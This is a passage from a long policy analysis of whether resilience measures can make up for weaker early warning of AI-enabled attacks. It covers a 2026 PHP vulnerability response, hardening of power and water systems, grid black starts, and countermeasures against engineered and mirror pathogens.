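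Each report also takes time to check. Between July and mid-October, the security team for the programming language PHP confirmed and published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. AI helps the team sort the reports, but it also produces many of them.

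An American executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that will coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). A clearinghouse can stop several companies from reporting the same flaw to one volunteer, but it doesn't remove the need for someone to write the patch.

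### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, which about 70 per cent of websites use, tested every step of this process. The flaws could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer finds the first signs of one flaw, but the security team can't agree on a fix |
| 30 July 2026 | The security company Calif begins an audit |
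| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the flaw; Calif shows that it could give attackers control of a server |
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers begin to circulate online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |
| 26 October | A researcher has recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers |
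| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix in October |

Calif's researchers, working with AI tools, took 12 days to show how dangerous the first flaw was, and the patch took another 71 days. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why nobody had fixed the flaw two years earlier. The security team had drawn up several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software, and the team needed a consensus to choose one. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could take over a server this way, so the work kept stalling. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

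Money was also short. PHP had one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, plus contractors and volunteers.

Before the release, the foundation gave the patch in confidence to large web hosts and to distributors, which package software for their own customers. Confidentiality lasted for weeks, then failed over two days. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. Early on 21 October, according to the foundation, the distributor Chainguard released the repaired software before the agreed time, so attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that Chainguard did not respond to requests for comment.

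In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) thinks the attempt on Amazon's decoy four days before the patches suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found the flaws themselves.

Some organisations disconnected before the patch was released or installed. Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. Disconnecting is crude, but it works against a flaw that nobody has fixed. It suits a news site better than a hospital, which may need its systems at any hour.

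Installing the patch was harder than downloading it. Many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The security researcher Adrian Sanabria pointed out that PHP is also built into old routers, storage devices and office equipment, though he considered these low-risk unless outsiders could reach them.

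Many servers had no official patch to install. PHP's developers patch only recent versions, and Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, found that about three in four PHP services that reveal their version ran one too old to get an official patch. Some hosts and distributors patch old versions themselves, so the share left without any fix should be lower. Talos, Cisco's security research group, estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

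If so, patching could at best halve the number of exposed systems. That is less than the 60 per cent cut in harm needed to compensate if the authorities stopped 50 per cent of plots instead of 80 per cent. However, the number of exposed systems is a poor measure of harm, because one large host may run thousands of busy websites, and the large hosts received the patch first.

The mass attack that many people expected did not come. Decoys run by a laboratory in Delft had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The only confirmed successes were 35 on decoys that Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had set up to be easy to attack. The company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European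 government agency because it could not confirm the connection.

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether this had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The flaws were very hard to exploit, and Sanabria found that none of the publicly available attack programs worked, which suggests an overreaction. But the security company Trail of Bits built a working one within days and kept it private. Its chief executive described it as reliable against ordinary servers. If a criminal group had built one first, unpatched servers would have been at serious risk.

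Delivering patches early to large hosts probably helped too, though nobody can say how much of the outcome was due to that and how much to luck. The episode was a good test of how quickly defenders can release and install a patch, but so few attackers got in that it showed little about how well defenders can recover.

### Defences that work without knowing the flaw

Some kinds of hardening protect software against flaws that nobody has found. The most thorough is to write programs in a memory-safe language, such as Rust, which automatically prevents common mistakes in how a program uses memory. Microsoft and Google have each found that such mistakes caused about 70 per cent of the serious flaws in some of their largest products. After Google began writing new parts of its Android phone system in memory-safe languages, the share of Android's flaws caused by these mistakes fell from 76 per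 cent in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025.

Both PHP flaws were mistakes of this kind. Websites written in PHP are largely protected from memory errors, but the program that runs them is written in C, an older language that requires programmers to manage memory themselves. Rewriting that program would take years and could break the many extensions that depend on it. Google got most of its improvement without rewriting old code, because most flaws appear in new code. That is less reassuring about PHP, because its two flaws had been there for more than a decade.

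Other measures limit what attackers can do once they get in. Under least privilege, each program and person has only the access they need. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the security company Malwarebytes as saying that an attacker who exploited the PHP flaws would have had the same permissions as PHP itself. On a carefully configured server, the attacker might only be able to deface the website, but on a carelessly configured one they could reach the customer database and the company's other systems. Network separation limits that spread by keeping, for example, the public website and the payroll on networks that can't reach each other.

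The NotPetya attack of June 2017 showed why patching needs this kind of support. Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw 105 days earlier, but the malicious program also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to enter patched ones. One unpatched computer could therefore expose a company that had patched all the others. The shipping firm Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. It had also lost nearly every copy of the records that control who may use its network. The only surviving copy was in Ghana, on a machine that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. An offline backup gives the same protection without depending on chance, provided that someone has practised restoring from it.

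| Defence | Works against an unknown flaw? | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | No | Closes one known way in | Many machines get the patch late or never |
| Memory-safe languages | Yes, for memory errors | Prevents a large class of flaws | Replacing old code takes years |
| Least privilege | Yes | Limits what an intruder can do | Wears away as staff grant exceptions |
| Network separation | Yes | Limits where an intruder can go | Gets in the way of ordinary work |
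| Offline backups | Yes | Speeds up recovery | Doesn't stop theft or the initial disruption |

None of these measures is certain to work. Zero Energy had stronger controls than the institute's earlier network, and two models still got through them. But barriers inside a network can slow an intruder down, giving the security team more time to notice, and backups are useful however the intruder got in. Both matter most where patching is hardest, as in power and water systems that operators can rarely shut down for maintenance.

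### The precedent of automated bug-finding

Security specialists have faced a similar situation before. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software has been "superhuman" at finding certain flaws for years. Fuzzers feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something fails, and other tools work out mathematically which inputs would cause a failure. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but they became mainly defensive because developers could use them with full access to their own programs and the security industry paid for much of the work. By 2025, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 security flaws.

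Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society absorbed a huge improvement in bug-finding without restricting who could use it, and may be able to do so again. There is good reason to expect this in the long run, because a developer who fixes a flaw removes it for every user who updates. Developers can also run the same AI model as the attackers before releasing a program, which would leave fewer flaws for attackers to find.

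The comparison has limits, though. A fuzzer usually produces a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out whether an attack is possible and how to carry it out. The new models can do this too, so an attacker needs less expertise than before. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely. If a hospital lets an AI system rearrange its network and the system makes a mistake, a ward could lose its computers, whereas an attacker loses little from a mistake on somebody else's network.

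Better bug-finding also doesn't protect organisations that don't install the fixes. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, using a flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk". They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing there, not only at technology companies. Testing would help, but a school with no security staff may be unable to act on what the testers find. Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent is therefore reassuring about software that somebody maintains, but much less so about the old PHP servers that Cran counted.

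For organisations like these, it may be more useful to have someone else do the patching. A school renting its website from a large, well-run host in October could have received the PHP patch without anyone at the school knowing it existed. Automatic updates do the same for phones and laptops, but they also carry a risk. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Developers can reduce that risk by sending each update to a small share of machines first and checking whether anything breaks, but they can't wait long when attacks may begin within a day of a patch's release.

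## Can power, water and other services keep running after an attack?

Many of the machines that run power stations and waterworks cannot install updates overnight as phones and laptops can. Even so, in most of the best-documented attacks, either customers never lost service or staff restored it within hours, often because people could operate the equipment without its computers. The main exception was an American fuel pipeline, which was shut down for five days. But none of these attacks destroyed equipment that takes years to replace.

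### Why control systems stay unpatched

An industrial control system is the set of computers, sensors and switches that runs a physical process, for example by opening a valve or disconnecting a power line. The computers closest to the machinery are small and specialised, and many are decades old. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, explains in McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) that nobody can update them on demand, because the manufacturer has to certify the fix first, the operator may have to shut the plant to install it, and for some devices no fix exists. A town with one water treatment plant can't shut it for longer than the town's stored water lasts.

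Manufacturers also stop issuing patches for controller models they have retired, and attackers routinely look for those models, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026).

### Limiting what an intruder can break

Operators therefore try to limit the harm an intruder can do. One way is to separate the control system from the office network and the internet, or to prepare to cut the links in an emergency. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, encourages operators to prepare to run their vital systems in isolation for three months and to rebuild them quickly from scratch. Its *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the reasons. CISA runs a similar programme in the United States and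 tells operators to assume that phones, the internet and suppliers may all be unreliable. The programme isn't binding (Crowell & Moring, *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*).

Physical safety devices protect the machinery if separation fails. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the computer commands. Some controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to their program until somebody turns it by hand. Electronic safety systems are less reliable because attackers can sometimes reach them too. At a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, intruders tampered with the safety controllers, which then shut the plant down.

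If the computers stop working, staff can operate pumps and switches by hand while colleagues install spare controllers or reload the old ones from a backup. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advise checking the backup first, in case the intruder has altered it too.

### How quickly services came back

| Case | Who was affected | Time to restore service | What helped | What slowed recovery |
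|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers | Up to 6 hours | Crews worked the substations by hand | Wrecked equipment took months to replace |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | The US East Coast, which got about 45% of its fuel this way | 5 days to restart | The control system itself was apparently unharmed | Poor preparation for manual operation, according to the regulator |
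| Iberian blackout, April 2025 (an accident) | More than 50 million people | Up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | Power from France and Morocco | Failed restarts and dead phones |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Plants heating homes for more than half a million people | Heat and power supplies continued | Security software and alert operators | Loss of remote control at 30 or more sites |
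| US waterworks, July 2026 | More than 100 systems targeted | About 90 minutes in one Minnesota town | Stored water and manual control | Attackers had locked staff out of the controllers |

In Ukraine, attackers took over the control computers of three regional electricity companies and disconnected dozens of substations. Crews drove out and switched them back on by hand. They could do this partly because the companies had automated fairly recently and still employed people who knew how to run the substations manually.

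Colonial, by contrast, isolated its vital equipment but then couldn't deliver fuel. The attackers got into its office computers, and the company halted the pipeline's control systems as a precaution, HSToday reports. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, and drivers made the shortage worse by hoarding petrol, according to JD Supra.

A year later the pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of $986,400, alleging that Colonial's failure to plan for a manual restart had contributed to the national effects, according to Luczak's *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*. The law firm Vinson & Elkins, in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, questioned whether it is safe to push a company into manual operation before it has assessed the situation. That worry is fair, since a mistake on a pipeline thousands of miles long could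 cause a spill, but it is also a good reason to decide beforehand which sections staff can safely run by hand, and to rehearse running them.

The attackers who struck Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, wanted only to destroy. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost their link to the grid companies but kept generating. The grid would have stayed stable even if all of them had stopped, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team. At a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to wipe the computers. There had been some warning, because logs showed suspicious activity at the plant from March onwards, though CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same people were responsible.

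The attackers did stop a turbine at a smaller plant that heats homes for 50,000 people, but its operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on. Investigators then spent more than three months finding out how the attackers had got in, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Manual control had an advantage over a patch here, because the operators could use it without knowing how the attackers had got in.

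In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant stopped. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, as ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) describes. Nobody lost water, because the town's tower usually holds enough for two days. Some other utilities lost pressure or had flooding, and CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices. The FBI and EPA found that the harm depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

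These attackers chose easy targets, such as devices connected directly to the internet with default passwords. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well small utilities would cope with a more capable intruder.

Repairing a damaged site can also take much longer than restoring the service. A cyberattack in July 2026 closed a small British generator for four days, but the government said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). A grid can easily do without one generator when many others can cover for it, but a town with a single waterworks has no other plant to fall back on.

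### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can start. After a total blackout the grid can't supply any, so engineers have to perform a black start. They begin with a station that can start by itself, such as a hydroelectric dam with a diesel generator or batteries. It sends power along a line to a larger station so that it can start too. The engineers reconnect customers a few at a time, because supply and demand have to match at every moment and a sudden jump in demand could shut everything down again. The stations and customers connected so far form a small working grid, called an island. Engineers build several islands, bring their alternating currents into step and join them. If a neighbouring country still has power, they can also rebuild the grid outwards from the border.

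The Iberian blackout is the best recent evidence on how well power grids withstand failures. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed after a minute and a half of rising voltage. In this cascading failure, generators disconnected to protect themselves, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that automatic equipment cut the links to the rest of Europe in time to stop the collapse from spreading there.

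Engineers used both methods of restarting. Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, and also drew power from France and Morocco. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the official investigation, reports that black starts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, which had to wait for power from their neighbours, and that phone systems failed at local grid companies and power stations. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by seven, 18 and a half hours after the collapse.

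That is a good result for a first attempt at restarting two countries' grids, but the conditions were favourable. It was a mild spring day, no large equipment needed replacing, and France still had power. If an attack had brought down the French grid too, the areas where black starts failed would have waited longer. Nobody was interfering with the restart either. In 2018 DARPA had engineers practise restarting a small grid on Plum Island, off New York, while another team played the attackers. Engineers under attack may not be able to trust their screens, which makes every reconnection slower and riskier.

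The investigators recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years and joint training for the companies involved. They also recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't depend on the public phone network. Twenty-four hours would have covered the Iberian restart with five and a half hours to spare, but that would be a small margin if hackers were slowing the work.

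### What could turn an outage into a catastrophe

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut power to more than four million homes and businesses, some of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Frozen equipment reduced the gas supply to power stations, and power cuts then stopped some of the machinery that produced and moved the gas. The grid came within about five minutes of total collapse, which would have forced operators to restart it from a complete shutdown, known as a black start, in freezing weather.

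The worst damage would be to large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance power lines and local networks. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most to order. In 2024 an advisory council to the US president reported waiting times of 80 to 210 weeks, or up to about four years. A grid can usually cope with losing a few. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a Californian substation, but the operator rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. The repairs took 27 days. A long blackout would be likely only if attackers destroyed more transformers than the grid could bypass or replace with spares.

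Explosives have kept power off for longer than any publicly known cyberattack. In Ukraine, customers had power back within six hours of the 2015 cyberattack, but parts of the country had all-day blackouts after Russian strikes in November 2026 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*).

Even repairable damage becomes serious if it happens in many places at once. If a region has ten repair crews and each can restore one site in two hours, ten sites will take two hours but 100 will take 20. When a storm hits one region, crews from others can usually make up the shortage. An AI-enabled attack could strike many regions together and leave no one free to help, according to an essay in Small Wars Journal. The attacks on waterworks were a mild example of such widespread disruption. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin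 that he couldn't recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. AI could make such campaigns easier, since a group can run many copies of a model in parallel. Contractors also tend to set up similar equipment for all their customers, so a method that works on one utility may work on others.

Backups can keep services running only for a limited time. When the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lost its outside power for 15 hours in November 2026, diesel generators kept its cooling and safety systems running. h.ua's *Запорізька АЕС втратила зовнішнє живлення та працює на дизель-генераторах* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that the plant had enough fuel to run a limited number of generators for about two weeks. An outage in autumn 2025 had lasted a month. In an outage that long, safety depends on deliveries of more diesel, which require passable roads and working fuel depots.

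Because of these limits, somewhat faster repairs can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose phone masts have batteries for four hours and a blackout lasts ten, so people have no signal for six. If engineers shorten the blackout by 36 per cent, to 6.4 hours, the time without a signal falls to 2.4 hours. That is a cut of 60 per cent, enough to offset a fall from 80 to 50 per cent in the share of plots stopped. Batteries that last 7.6 hours would achieve the same cut without faster repairs. However, a few extra hours of battery make almost no difference in a blackout that lasts a month.

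### Does hardening pay whatever the cause?

Supporters of resilience often argue that hardening infrastructure is worthwhile even if no attack comes, because storms and accidents also cause outages. Kevin Morley of the American Water Works Association told McLaughlin that utilities can't stop attackers from trying, just as they can't stop a hurricane, so they manage vulnerabilities and consequences instead.

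The case for some measures is strong because they help after almost any disaster, even before anyone knows what has happened. Examples are spare transformers, black-start generators and stored water. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that a series of failures hit American banks, a Microsoft service and air traffic control in November 2026, and that officials found no evidence of an attack. An airport with a working fallback could have used it without waiting for officials to decide whether there had been an attack.

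A defence that also reduces damage from ordinary disasters doesn't have to prevent as much damage from attacks to be worth its cost. Suppose a backup generator costs $100,000 a year and prevents $80,000 a year of storm damage on average. It is worth buying if it prevents another $20,000 a year of damage from attacks, which is much easier to believe than $100,000. The US National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that protecting utilities and transport against natural hazards saves about $4 for every $1 spent, though that figure comes from a small set of projects. Some measures also don't help against both threats, such as raising equipment above flood level, which doesn't keep out hackers, or separating networks, which doesn't help in a flood.

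Some measures against accidents may make attacks easier. In Spain, devices that could have held the voltage down had to be connected by hand, and staff had no time to do so. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that only about 58 per cent of the devices' capacity was connected when the collapse began. It recommended automatic control and better real-time monitoring of small solar installations. Both are sensible, but if companies connect the new equipment carelessly, they will give intruders more ways in. The case for hardening services "whatever the cause" therefore supports buying spares and practising restarts, but each digital improvement needs its own security check.

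Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, wants Congress to put at least $3 billion over several years into cybersecurity grants for states and towns, according to ASIS International. Part of the money would replace ageing controls in waterworks and help them operate safely without computers. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so $3 billion would average at most $20,000 each, even if all of it went to them. That might pay for a secure internet gateway and some training at a small plant, but probably not for new controls at a large one. Spending the money first on plants that serve many people and have no manual fallback would do more good than sharing it out equally.

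### Can anyone still do it by hand?

Automation is removing the people many of these recoveries relied on. Polish wind and solar farms typically connect to the grid through substations with no staff on site. Cavendish, Vermont, had only two water operators when NPR interviewed one of them in 2025. Plymouth, Minnesota, switched to manual operation after finding compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Keeping one person at each of those 16 sites around the clock would take about 67 people working 40-hour weeks. Because tanks and sewers fill slowly, a few workers can drive between sites instead, but they might struggle to keep that up for the three months that the Australian guidance suggests.

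Even when a utility has enough staff, workers who have only ever monitored the system on a screen may not know which valve to turn. The FBI and EPA tell utilities to practise manual operation and to test their backup plans routinely. Drills take staff time, and a utility with two operators has little to spare.

A plant can be automatic without being connected to the internet. A controller can keep a tank full with no outside link, and a wind turbine can go on generating when its owner loses contact with it. Operators whose equipment works this way need manual skills only when the local controller fails. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has gone further and kept remote technology out of his wastewater system, because securing it would take too much money, time and expertise. That is practical for a small town, but a national grid changes too quickly for people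 to balance it by hand. Its operators need automatic controls that work in isolation, and enough trained staff to restart the system when those controls fail.

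## Against which threats can resilience not replace warning?

Resilience works only if something is left to save after an attack begins, and there is time to save it. When attackers stopped the water plant in Braham, the town had a full water tower and staff who could restore a backup. Other attacks would leave no time to respond, or do damage nobody could repair. If early warning of those attacks weakens, better hospitals and backups can't make up for it, and societies will have to rely more on other kinds of prevention, such as guarding dangerous materials or agreeing not to do certain research.

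### Five tests

Five questions help to identify these threats. Each "yes" weakens the case for relying on resilience.

1. **Too fast:** does the harm happen before any response can act?
2. **Irreversible:** does the attack change the world in a way that nobody can undo?
3. **Too large:** does the damage exceed what a society can treat, repair or replace?
4. **Hidden:** does the attack stay unnoticed until it is too late to limit it?
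5. **Response disabled:** can the attacker disable the response, or repeat the attack until the responders are exhausted?

Every death is permanent, so the second question is whether the harm is permanent for society as a whole. For example, a city can rebuild after a bombing, but nobody can bring back an extinct species.

A "yes" matters because it limits how far resilience can reduce harm. Let f be the share of the harm from a successful attack that resilience could not prevent at any realistic cost. Harm per success can then never fall below f × h. To break even when the share of plots stopped falls from w to v, it has to fall to h × (1 − w) / (1 − v). Resilience can therefore offset the loss of warning only if

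f ≤ (1 − w) / (1 − v)

If the share of plots stopped falls from 80 to 50 per cent, resilience can compensate if it can prevent at least 60 per cent of the harm from the plots that succeed. If the share falls from 99 to 50 per cent, resilience would have to prevent at least 98 per cent of that harm, which would be possible for hardly any violent attack.

The value of f for a real threat is an estimate. For nuclear and conventional weapons, the estimate can draw on physics and past attacks, but for most of the other threats below it relies on reasoning about events that have never happened.

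### Nuclear, chemical and explosive attacks

A nuclear explosion destroys the centre of a city within seconds, too fast for any response, and no affordable hardening would protect the people there. It could also injure far more people than hospitals could treat. The United States has about 2,000 specialist beds for burn patients, and one bomb could burn many times that number. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons are a good example of a threat that gets through however much the defender spends, at least before missile defence. A missile shield would not stop a bomb that terrorists smuggled in by lorry.

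Resilience can still save many people outside the zone of destruction. Fallout radiation drops to about a tenth of its early level after seven hours and a hundredth after two days, so people who stay inside a solid building for the first day or two avoid most of the dose.

The main protection against nuclear terrorism is control of materials. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very difficult to produce and which governments guard. An AI model can replace an adviser but can't supply either metal. Losing tips from recruits and relatives therefore matters less here than for most other threats, even though resilience could do little to replace them.

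Control of materials can lapse, too. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* notes that the US military accidentally dropped four hydrogen bombs on Spain in 1966 and took nearly four months to find the last one. The safeguards against states are the threat of retaliation and the norms that have helped prevent any nuclear attack since 1945. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could strengthen these safeguards by reducing false alarms about missile launches, but that an AI-enabled cyberattack might trigger a launch.

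Chemical and explosive attacks also act too fast for resilience to protect the people closest to them. Suppose a bomb would kill 100 people, 70 of them instantly. Perfect medical care would save the other 30, cutting deaths by 30 per cent. But if the share of attacks stopped by warning fell from 80 to 50 per cent, resilience would have to cut deaths per attack by 60 per cent to keep expected deaths the same.

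But a country can recover from such an attack, because explosions and poisons don't reproduce. Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and sent over 5,000 to hospital, most with mild symptoms or none. Stocks of antidotes and staff trained in decontamination can reduce deaths among those who survive the first minutes.

The exception would be an attack on a large store of toxic chemicals. An industrial leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Response is too slow to help in such cases, but hardening can work, because a factory can keep a smaller stock further from homes so that a release harms fewer people.

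Preventing ordinary bombings depends mainly on intelligence, and these are the plots the police know best. Controls on the sale of ingredients also help.

### A pathogen that spreads silently

HIV spread for decades before scientists discovered it in the 1980s, because severe symptoms typically take eight to ten years to appear. *The Four Pillars* describes an airborne equivalent as a worst case, in which most of the world catches the virus before anyone realises how dangerous it is. If 100 people were infected at the start and the number doubled every ten days without slowing, all eight billion people would be infected in under nine months, years before most of the first victims fell seriously ill.

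This attack is hidden, which defeats most of the usual response, though clean air would still slow the spread.

Continuous sequencing of wastewater or patient samples could find the virus, but officials would then have to decide whether to close schools before it was known to have made anyone sick. That decision would be hard because sewage contains many harmless viruses that nobody has described. Signs of genetic engineering would make it easier.

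*The Four Pillars* argues that AI good enough to disguise a pathogen should also be good enough to recognise one, since checking is generally easier than creating. That seems right for a DNA order already on a supplier's computer, but AI can't recognise a pathogen in places where nobody takes samples.

The long delay before symptoms also means that if a monitoring network found the virus early, people already infected might still have years to receive a treatment. Effective drug combinations for HIV arrived in 1996, about 15 years after doctors first described AIDS. That was too late for millions of patients but in time for many others who already had the virus. AI-designed drugs could be more useful against such a virus than in a fast epidemic.

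Resilience can therefore replace some of the lost warning, but only if somebody pays for detection every year, even when it finds nothing. Prevention has to cover the rest, through DNA screening and limits on who can use the most capable biological AI tools. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, whose paper has resilience in its title, also want federal safety tests for high-risk AI models and controls on access to the most sensitive biological data.

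### Several pathogens at once

Vaccines and drugs are usually specific to one disease, so each extra pathogen adds a separate job for the same laboratories, factories and trial staff. If a country could develop two vaccines at a time and each took 100 days, the last of six would be ready after 300 days. Patients with different diseases would arrive at the same hospitals, often with similar early symptoms, and people who had recovered from one disease could still catch another.

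The attacker also has a cost advantage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent more than $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the defender in such a case spends at least 1,000 times as much as the attacker. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a companion essay to *The Four Pillars*, calls preparing for one type of pathogen after another "fundamentally doomed" against a deliberate attacker, who can switch to one the defender hasn't prepared for.

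Pathogen-agnostic defences don't have this weakness, so they would have to carry a much larger share of the response than they did in 2020.

An attacker might also hold back a second pathogen until hospitals had used up their supplies. The first attack would then be a warning of the second, and investigating it would matter as much as treating its victims. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to build a national capability to determine quickly whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. If that takes months, the police may not start looking for the attackers until after the second release.

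Preparing several pathogens takes more work than preparing one, which gives the plotters more chances to fail or attract notice. But a group that had succeeded once would already have the equipment and skills, so the second pathogen would probably be easier than the first. The chance of preparing both is therefore higher than it would be if the attempts were independent.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one.

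Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to make such bacteria themselves. The group warned that mirror bacteria might grow unchecked in people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The bacteria could also persist in soil and water, because viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

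In 2024 the scientists thought the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away, and in Think Global Health two of them estimated 10 to 30 years. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that this ability is growing, according to BBC Science Focus. AI-assisted research could bring it sooner than the scientists estimated. Snyder-Beattie cites a possible cost of $500 million, far more than any known terrorist group could afford, but fears that AI will gradually lower the barrier.

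#### What medicine could do

Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test drugs on, but researchers can test the mirror image of a drug on ordinary bacteria instead. Reversing both the drug and the bacterium leaves the fit between them unchanged, so the mirror drug should affect ordinary bacteria exactly as the original would affect mirror bacteria. Kleinman and colleagues tested four approved antibiotics this way in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*. The mirror versions had little or no effect on ordinary bacteria, which implies that the originals would do little against mirror bacteria. By the same logic, mirror versions of existing antibiotics could treat mirror infections if companies learned to make them in quantity.

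The study also found that reversed fragments of bacterial protein can provoke strong antibody responses when attached to a carrier, so a vaccine may be possible. Kleinman and colleagues expect such measures to give people "some limited protection". A reviewer for the journal eLife noted that they had not tested whether the antibodies help kill bacteria, and that their safety test in mice used only single doses.

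Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, name two existing families of antibiotics, the fluoroquinolones and the sulphonamides, that should remain potent against mirror bacteria. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports computer simulations in which most antibiotics were ineffective but highly flexible ones were more promising.

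The greater difficulty is that antibiotics normally work alongside the immune system. Cooper and Sweere compare infection with mirror bacteria to two inherited disorders that each disable part of a child's immune defences. At least 40 per cent of patients with these disorders die despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria might evade more defences than either disorder removes. Supply would also run short. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all American antibiotic production, including drugs for farm animals, would cover about 10 per cent of the population, and people might need a dose every day for life.

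Nobody has a plausible way to treat the rest of nature for mirror bacteria. Spraying antibiotics could protect small areas, but the bacteria would return once the spraying stopped. A predator engineered to eat only mirror bacteria would start to die out as its prey became scarce, and the surviving bacteria would multiply again. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that countermeasures for every affected species would probably be impossible.

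#### Reasons for doubt

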